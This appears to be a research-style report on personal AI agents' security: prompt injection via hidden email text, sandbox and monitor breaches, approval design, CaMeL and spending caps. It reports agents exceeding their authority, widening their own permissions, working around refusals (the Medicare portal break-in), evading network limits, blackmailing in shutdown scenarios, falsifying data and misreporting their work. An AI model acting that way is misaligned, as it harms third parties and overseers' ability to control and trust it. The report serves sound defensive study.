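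Even a skill written in good faith may depend on code that its author didn't write. In early 2026, an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a JavaScript library, and released a version that installed remote-control software. Zheng and colleagues report that this affected systems running OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw's security record

Many of OpenClaw's known problems also occur in ordinary software. One early flaw let an attacker take complete control of a user's OpenClaw if the user clicked a malicious link. In March 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet and leaking passwords and access tokens. China's national computer emergency centre also warned about the software. In another study that Zheng and colleagues cite, OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

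Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, studied weaknesses that users and developers had reported in 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues in OpenClaw's code repository. They identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. Most involved poor access control, exposed data, injected commands or unsafe execution of code. The researchers didn't check whether an attacker could exploit each one. OpenClaw's developers had closed 137 of the 180 issues by the time of the study.

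This record looks worse than those of Muse, Duet or dots, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Anyone can download OpenClaw, read its code and attack their own copy, while outsiders can test the commercial agents only in limited ways. OpenClaw's users also choose their own model and settings, so one user's copy may be far safer than another's.

### Reasons for less alarm

On AgentDojo, first attempts at an attack succeeded 11.9% of the time against Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.7% of the time against version 1.1. Together with Anthropic's results, this is strong evidence that models have become harder to fool with the attacks that companies test. It is weaker evidence that they can resist new attacks, as Anthropic's change of test showed, or attacks hidden in less familiar places.

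An attacker also needs a motive and a route, and there is little public evidence of criminals successfully hijacking personal agents through email. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, the firm Sublime Security describes phishing emails from spring 2026 that contained long passages of hidden, harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel. The senders apparently hoped to make AI spam filters classify the emails as safe. "We did not see it work," said Luke Wescott, who studies such threats at the firm.

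By October, criminals had become more direct. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda found emails containing a conventional lure for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda didn't say how common these emails were. The person still had to open the attachment, so the criminals were using the assistant to persuade its user rather than having it act on its own.

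Attackers will have more reason to go further as agents gain access to more accounts. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 27% to their calendars and 20% to financial accounts.

However, an agent may catch fraud that a person would miss. It can compare the payment details in every clinic email with those on earlier invoices, which a busy person rarely does. Meta tested a similar ability with 107 tasks in which the agent's workspace contained a danger unknown to the user, or the user's request was reckless. Muse Spark 1.1 pointed out the danger in 90% of runs, and the weakest model in only 14%. When Muse Spark 1.1 recognised a danger, it almost always avoided the harmful action. Meta designed the test around coding agents, and all the models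 scored much lower on a harder version with several rounds of conversation.

An agent's warning can also come too late. TechRadar reports that Manus, another AI agent, spotted a hidden instruction in an email and told its owner. Researchers at Salt Labs then disguised an instruction more thoroughly, and Manus ran the code before giving a warning. Manus's maker has since fixed this flaw.

An agent could therefore protect its user from some fraud while exposing them to attacks that would not work on a person, such as instructions hidden in white text. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could send the same mix of ordinary phishing and hidden instructions to people with and without agents, and compare how much money and private information each group loses.

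## Sandboxes, approvals and limits on data flow

Even models that resist most hidden instructions follow some of them, and any model can misread a request. Personal agents therefore have safeguards meant to limit the harm when this happens. Sheasha writes that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training lowers the chance, but each new account or permission increases the possible damage. If training halves the chance of failure while new accounts and permissions triple the possible damage, the expected harm rises by half.

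| Safeguard | What it checks | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Which files, networks and machines the agent can reach | Damage outside the boundary | Less access, and more software that can break |
| Approval requests | One action or plan at a time | Any bad action that the user notices | The user's time and attention |
| Limits on data flow | Where information came from and where it is going | Theft and misuse through hidden instructions | Tasks in which a message decides what to do next |
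| Prohibitions | The type of action, or the amount of money | The banned action, even if the user approves it | Legitimate uses of that action |

### Muse's Secure VM and its Sentinel

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that has its own files and operating system but shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. Meta's design, called Secure VM, has two boundaries. The outer one separates the machine from Meta's systems and from other users' machines.

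The inner boundary separates the "runtime cell", where the agent works, from the services that hold credentials and check its actions. Full administrator rights inside the cell give very few rights outside it, so an attacker who took over the agent completely should still be confined to the cell. One of the outside services uses separate models to check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for prompt injection and other threats.

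AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* explains that another outside service, Sentinel, must approve every request before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can pass a request, block it or refer it to the user, and the agent can't override the decision. According to Meta, Sentinel compares the agent's actions, and the information it sends out, with the permissions the user has granted. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check of this kind for its own agents.

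In the dental errand, Sentinel could allow a search for the clinic's opening hours and hold the message to the sister for approval. It would offer less protection against a message telling the employer about the blood thinners if the user had given Muse standing permission to send mail, because that permission can cover harmful emails as well as useful ones.

### How the boundaries held up

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a flaw in Muse's outer boundary that could have let a user into sensitive internal databases. Meta's engineers fixed it and several other flaws before the launch. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch* adds that an anonymous source at Meta called the fix hasty and said many leading engineers considered a major breach inevitable. This is one person's view, although internal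 messages do describe a frantic effort.

In September, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to one user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, which The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* describes as the third-highest of five levels, and later lowered it to SEV-3. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the attack required the user to ask Muse to process a malicious page and then click "allow" on a security notice. Meta then made the notice more prominent, so the protection still relied on the user reading it.

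TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* reports that a separate September flaw in Muse's Mac app could let an attacker who already controlled the Mac take over Muse and use its access to other apps. Meta later said it had fixed the flaw and considered the risk low. But isolating an agent in the cloud offers little protection against someone who controls the device the user gives it orders from.

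The most serious public findings came in November from the security firm NebuSec. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that the attack needed only one malicious web page. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, describes how far the researchers got in their laboratory test:

- **Chats and memories.** The page could copy and alter them without triggering an approval request.
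- **The whole cloud machine.** By combining further flaws, the researchers gained full control of it, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself.
- **Other people's data.** They did not reach other users' machines or the shared server that runs them all.

NebuSec says it published its findings after Meta had fixed every flaw. As of 22 November, Meta had not publicly confirmed this or said whether anyone had exploited the flaws earlier.

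The inner boundary therefore failed while the outer one held. This was much better for Meta's users as a group than a breach of the shared server, which could have exposed many of them at once. But the outer boundary did little to protect an individual user, whose mail, memories and passwords were all on the machine that NebuSec controlled. An attacker could also have shown the same page to many users and compromised them one at a time.

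Sentinel was vulnerable partly because it shares a machine with the agent. Nvidia has announced a design that separates the two. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry, a watchdog that runs on its own processor between the agent and its model and can stop the agent if it tries to cross its boundary. An attacker who controlled the agent's machine would still have to defeat the watchdog separately. The design requires particular hardware, and Nvidia is offering it to organisations, so it won't help someone running an agent on an old laptop.

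Meta also pays outsiders to find flaws. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings among more than 630 submissions. The largest award was for a flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens on employees' test machines, about four months before launch. Another researcher earned $90,000 for getting past the filter meant to hide one-time passcodes in a user's email from Muse. These awards are evidence that Meta looks for flaws and repairs them, but they don't show how many remain. Meta says its classifiers now detect one rewarded prompt injection and 100 variations of it. It hasn't published an independent check of that claim, or how often the classifiers flag harmless pages.

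### What isolation costs and what it misses

Anthropic's experience with Cowork illustrates the drawbacks of sandboxing. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. When the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, which is less useful than watching live.

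Cowork lets a user share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last option suits a folder of family photos because the agent can sort and rename them, but a bad command can't delete the originals.

The best argument for isolation comes from a test that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting into Claude Code a request that looked routine but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't prevent this, because the instruction came from the user. A boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the upload, would have protected them however the model interpreted the request.

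But a boundary around a computer doesn't protect accounts held elsewhere. Cowork's virtual machine limits the agent to the folder the user chose, but once the user adds a connector to their mailbox, a mistake can affect their email too. Highly capable models may also escape the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for such models, and OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings.

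### Who should write an approval request

An approval request is useful only if it describes the action accurately. Suppose the forged clinic email has led the agent to conclude that the clinic needs some documents, and the agent writes its own request: "Send the clinic the paperwork for your new appointment?" Most people would approve it. The request repeats the agent's mistake, so reading it can't help the user discover the forgery.

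The harness can write a better approval request from the tool call, which contains the real recipient and attachments. The user would see something like "Send three letters from your health insurer to an address you have never written to." If the agent's explanation appears as well, the screen should label it as the agent's. Software outside the model should block the action until the user answers, since a model that has misunderstood its task may act without requesting approval.

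Meta says Muse's approval requests show exactly what the agent is about to do. Users must approve every purchase but can give standing permission for other steps. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let Claude read a calendar automatically but require approval before it sends an invitation.

### How often people say yes

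Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A user who refuses only the 7% of requests that are bad has the same approval rate as one who refuses 7% at random. To tell them apart, researchers would need to insert harmful requests and count how many people approve them. Anthropic's usage figures don't include such a test. Fatigue is still plausible, since few people would read the fiftieth request of the day as closely as the first.

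Experienced users turn off many of the approval requests. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

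That can work well for a programmer who watches the screen and can undo a bad edit. It suits a personal agent much less well, because the agent may act while its user is asleep, and interrupting it doesn't recall an email it has already sent. Anthropic warns that the method requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent strays.

One remedy is to have the agent ask for permission less often. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox in which it could work freely, permission requests fell by 84%. A sandbox prevents fewer requests when an agent runs personal errands, because messages, bookings and payments all require access to something outside it.

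Anthropic also offers Plan Mode in Claude Code, which lets the user review and edit a whole plan before work starts. One decision replaces dozens, and people may give it more thought. But the plan for the dental errand might include only "pay a deposit if the clinic asks", since the agent doesn't yet know the amount or the recipient, so the payment would still need its own approval request.

### A classifier in place of the user

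In Anthropic's auto mode, a model called a classifier handles many approvals by judging whether each action is safe enough to run. Duet uses auto mode for most actions other than messages and payments. As *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents a misguided agent from arguing for its action and keeps text hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier.

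In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real cases in which Claude had done more than its user asked.

The last figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. They were also coding cases. Duet's miss rate could be higher because an overeager email to a landlord may look like any other email, whereas an overeager command that deletes a branch of a project looks suspicious. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code don't measure this difference.

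Auto mode is clearly safer for someone who had turned off every permission request. Someone who reads each request carefully would lose some protection by switching, but would be interrupted far less often.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Approvals and classifiers screen actions one at a time. Limits on data flow restrict which information can influence an action and where that information can go afterwards.

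An attack on Cowork shows why a list of approved addresses isn't enough to stop data leaks. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work, so Anthropic's address was on the approved list, and the sandbox allowed the upload as designed. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account each request uses.

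Duet limits what it shares by type of data. According to The Indian Express, a classifier is meant to keep it from sharing card numbers and government ID numbers, and it shares health or financial details only on the user's explicit instruction. Requiring that instruction would help keep the blood thinners out of an email to the employer, but the user would also have to remember to tell Duet to mention them to the dentist, who needs to know.

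Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a more general test. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It reads content that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but widens the last property to cover harms other than data theft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends requiring a person's approval or another reliable check. The dental errand needs all three, as does much of what Meta markets Muse for, so Muse depends on approval requests and Sentinel.

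Splitting a task into sessions can sometimes satisfy the rule. For example, one session reads the clinic's email and notes the phone number, and a fresh session makes the call. But if the note also includes some of the attacker's text, the second session has read untrusted content. A false note planted in long-term memory causes the same problem.

### Moving the appointment under CaMeL

CaMeL deals with this by deciding what the agent will do before any model reads the email. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an ordinary program, called an interpreter, that runs the plan. The researchers didn't design it around phone calls, but with a calling tool added, it could handle the dental errand like this:

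1. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program: find the clinic's email, extract the phone number, look up free times, call the clinic, pay any deposit, update the calendar and message the sister.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email. It can only fill in the blanks the program gives it, such as a phone number.
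4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The policies are up to whoever sets up the system. Sensible ones for this errand might give these results:

| Value | Source | What the policy allows |
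|---|---|---|
| Clinic's phone number | An email | A call, if the number matches the user's contacts; otherwise ask |
| Free times next week | The calendar | Sharing with the clinic, without the reasons for other times being taken |
| New appointment time | The clinic, by phone | Adding to the calendar and sending to the sister |
| Deposit amount and recipient | The clinic, by phone | Payment only after the user sees both |
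| Letters from the health insurer | The mailbox | Nothing, because no step in the program uses them |

Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the insurer's letters. This may well fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The protection works whether or not the model detects the attack, which is why the researchers can call it provable.

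A forged email can still supply a false phone number, so the program's planned call to the clinic reaches the attacker instead. CaMeL records that the number came from an email and can prompt the user to confirm it, but it can't determine whether the email is genuine. It also can't stop the second model from misreading a date, or guarantee that a summary of a hostile email is accurate.

The guarantee reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with hidden attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, because writing and correcting a program takes more tokens than choosing one action at a time.

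Some failures follow from the design. If a user asks the agent to "do whatever the school's email asks", the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. If the system relaxed the rule for this request, anyone who sent an email that appeared to come from the school could write the program.

Websites are harder still, because an agent normally looks at each page before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes out the possible branches in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. On OSWorld, the test of short computer tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker can also alter a page so that the agent takes the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. For now, the method works far better for agents that use connectors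 than for those that use a browser.

Commercial agents can use parts of this idea. Anthropic describes using a subagent to read untrusted material and return only structured facts to the main agent. It warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would trust the original material.

### Spending caps and banned actions

A prohibition is the simplest safeguard, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Duet's ban on moving money between accounts or trading shares applies even when the user approves. It would therefore stop a transfer even if the user had been tricked into approving it, as the employee was tricked into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code.

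Despite the ban, Duet can still make purchases, so a fraudster could set up a fake shop and get paid if the user approved the purchase. The ban also blocks some errands that people would like to delegate, such as topping up a current account before the rent is due.

A spending cap allows payments but limits the loss. If a wallet permits $200 a month, an agent that goes wrong can spend at most $200 before the next month begins. The wallet or bank should enforce the cap, because compaction could remove one that exists only as an instruction in the chat, as may have happened to Summer Yue's order to wait. OpenClaw users can similarly limit losses with a prepaid card that holds only what they can afford to lose.

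Caps work less well against small, repeated fraud. A fraudulent $15 subscription fits under a $200 limit, and an attacker who charges 100,000 users once collects $1.5 million. Users are also more likely to raise a low cap. Someone who raises it to $2,000 to book a holiday may forget to lower it again, so an increase that expires automatically would be safer.

### What strict limits rule out

Strict limits make an agent very little less useful for research and monitoring. A read-only agent can still find the forgotten invoice, warn about a price rise or draft a reply, and the user does the last step. Errands whose steps are known in advance, like booking the dental appointment, remain possible with a few approvals.

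These limits are most restrictive for tasks in which an outsider's message determines the next step. An agent with a fixed plan can't negotiate freely with a landlord or handle whatever arrives from the school. One that needs approval for every message can't answer an advertisement for a flat while its user is asleep, even if the flat will be gone by morning. Makers sell personal agents partly on their ability to do such tasks, so they have a reason to loosen the limits. Loosening them for a particular task, with a time limit and a small budget, would make more sense than loosening them for everything the agent does.

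Defenders of large commercial agents argue, reasonably, that one well-guarded agent could be safer than a collection of poorly guarded ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents that users run themselves. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, and running them securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. The researchers think established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the weaknesses, and a company is much better able to apply them than most users.

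However, giving one agent access to everything makes each failure more damaging. Suppose ten apps each hold one account and each have a 2% chance of a breach in a year. On average, the user loses 0.2 accounts a year. The average is the same for a single agent with a 2% chance of a breach and access to all ten accounts, but the user loses them all at once, and a thief can combine what is in them. The agent has to be considerably safer than a typical app to make up for this.

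It also has to be safer even though it doesn't replace the apps. The mail provider, the bank and the clinic still hold their own copies of the user's data after an agent connects to them, so for most people the agent adds to the risks they already had. The argument for a single agent is strongest when the alternative is a separate AI agent in every app, each with its own flaws. Even then, one company could supply the agent and its defences but run it in separate compartments for the bank, the mailbox and the web browser, with only a few labelled facts passing between them. The agent could then work across apps without any one compartment having access to everything.

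## When the agent goes beyond what its user authorised

Sandboxes and injection filters do little to stop an agent from exceeding its authority, because the agent is using access the user gave it to finish a job the user wants done.

### Making room for the dentist

Suppose the user asks the agent to move a dental appointment to next week, and the clinic's only opening is on Wednesday at ten. The calendar shows a physiotherapy session at that hour. The agent finds the physiotherapist's confirmation email, clicks the cancellation link, takes the dental slot and tells the user only that they are booked for Wednesday at ten.

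The report is true, and the agent didn't misread anything. It had permission to read mail, browse the web and edit the calendar, so no technical control stopped it. But the user authorised a change to only one appointment, and may have waited six weeks for the other. Software can enforce permissions, but it can't easily enforce the scope of a task, which is mostly in the user's head.

The agent would have prevented the problem by asking, "The only opening clashes with physio. Should I take it or wait another week?" But the same question would have been a nuisance if the clash had been with a reminder to water the plants. CBS News reports that Sam Altman invited customers to delegate to dots as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". A chief of staff can make such decisions without asking after months of learning which appointments the boss will give up, while the agent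 may have only a calendar entry that reads "physio, 10:00".

### Why agents overreach

Most requests leave things out. Anthropic points out that an agent can fill some gaps by looking things up, but only the user can settle questions of preference. For example, the agent can look up the clinic's opening hours, but it has to ask whether the user would give up physiotherapy. Anthropic therefore trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, which suggests that it responds to difficulty but doesn't show that it asks about the right things.

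Models also tend to act when in doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind dots, attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. Hyrax (2026) cites an example from OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It didn't find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7.

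Training can encourage this if the grader checks only the result, because it then rewards the agent for booking Wednesday, whatever the agent cancelled along the way. Suppose a finished task earns one point and stopping earns nothing. The grader detects a forbidden shortcut with probability *c*, and then deducts *L* points instead of awarding one. When the permitted route fails, the shortcut earns (1 − *c*) − *cL* on average, which is more than zero whenever *c* is below 1/(1 + *L*). If the penalty is one point, the grader has to detect more than half of all shortcuts to make stopping the better choice, compared with more than one in ten if the penalty is nine points.

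Graders make mistakes, and if they sometimes punish legitimate persistence, such as phoning a busy clinic a second time, the agent will learn from heavier penalties to give up early. OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions in training, but it still has to decide how much loss of persistence to accept.

Finally, the agent could cancel the physiotherapy only because its access was wider than its task. An agent may also widen its own access. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without being asked, Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions.

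### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI tests for overreach in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The tasks are designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions for when the model should stop and get approval. Users get the policy by default.

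| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Some rows exceed the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur. The newer model does much better and depends less on the written policy. The policy did not reduce that model's data leaks. These rates come from hard cases and are far too high to apply to ordinary errands. Even so, a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is a good reason to have the wallet enforce a spending limit.

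Another test, closer to the physiotherapy problem, checks whether the model respects a barrier such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the barriers were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the product's other safeguards.

OpenAI also tested dots on a series of tasks in which the scope changed, often without the user announcing it. The dot had to infer the new limits from records, earlier decisions and common sense. It exceeded its scope in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. If each intervening task added the same independent risk, the rate with ten would be 1 − 0.914², or about 16.5%, slightly lower than the measured rate. OpenAI rated the violations as moderate, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, and found no severe ones. But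 a personal agent may handle hundreds of tasks for the same person, far more than this test covers.

Dots did much better when someone stated the limits. In a test where permissions or circumstances changed mid-task, dots passed all 17 cases with an explicit permission change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar difference when it gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

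In a subset of the AISI runs likely to produce trouble, Astra considered the scope of the exercise every time but often attacked anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out these attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is the better-behaved model, although Astra may have realised that the targets weren't real.

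For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 cases from Astra and 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's rate were the same for personal errands, someone who delegated ten a day would have about two such cases a year. Errands offer fewer powerful tools than engineering does, but they involve more people who can't undo what happens to them.

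OpenAI also monitors Astra's work for customers. Monitoring can limit a long intrusion, but an errand such as cancelling a physiotherapy session takes seconds and may be over before anyone reacts. When an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

### The model that OpenAI held back

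At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said the company had taken particular care to teach the model to "stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. But it also kept going without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found it hard to balance the two.

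OpenAI's public statements give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Altman called the difference slight. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it presumably judged that version good enough.

Jain also criticised how the withheld model "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model described its actions inaccurately. This makes overreach much worse, because a user who doesn't know that the agent cancelled the physiotherapy session can't try to get it back.

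### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during a research task. OpenAI had asked it to look into public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents presented to parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

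The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with overall figures for the country's public health insurance and medicine subsidies. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent kept trying other methods, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. It eventually found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

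Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records, which are stored on other systems. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the break-in around 11 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. It emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government had also failed to notice the intrusion.

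Over a separate incident that month, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models (Fortune, 2026). That may be true, but OpenAI could have phoned the server's owner without one.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and made the case public on 24 September. The agency switched off the portal, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, with powers to penalise companies that don't report security incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation is due in 2027. The federal police did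 not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

The research question was harmless, and a person who met the same refusals would probably have emailed the agency for the figures. The agent instead treated the refusals as a technical problem to solve. The party that bore the consequences had never dealt with OpenAI, so no approval setting on the agent's side could have given it a say.

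### Blackmail in a fictional mailbox

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately harms the organisation it works for. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had a standing goal of promoting American competitiveness. It read in company emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. It could send messages without approval.

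Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair for blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves or to threaten anyone. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

Critics objected that the setting was contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The scenario placed a damaging secret beside the threat of shutdown and left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like this. The models may also have recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Such statements may not reflect what drives a model's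 behaviour, but the difference is hard to explain if the model was only playing a role.

Anthropic has since reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward blackmails anyone in this test. But developers have known about the scenario since 2025, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in unpublished scenarios.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour in either direction.

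### What carries over to the home

The 2025 blackmail rates are almost no help in estimating how often Muse or Duet would threaten its user. The test models had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and were about to be replaced, whereas a personal agent is normally doing a task and has no stake in the outcome. The Medicare agent also ran without the safeguards of a finished product.

Other features of the tests also occur in personal use, some to a greater degree. A personal agent may have access to more private information than most company mailboxes contain, including details of its user's health, debts and quarrels. It also acts with the user's authority, since shops accept its payments and relatives read its messages as coming from the user.

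A domestic version of the mailbox result would probably be milder and serve the user's own aims. Say the sister can't drive on Wednesday. The agent has read that she owes the user $400, so it mentions the loan when it asks her to reconsider. It hasn't threatened her and may well get the lift, but it has used a private matter to pressure her in a way the user would never have approved. Researchers could test for this quite easily by giving agents ordinary errands and useful but inappropriate information, with no threat of shutdown.

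Getting around a refusal seems a more likely problem than either kind of pressure. If the clinic's website says patients must phone to change an appointment, the agent might look for another way into the booking system. Astra's 19% rate on warnings in low-stakes work makes this easier to imagine than blackmail.

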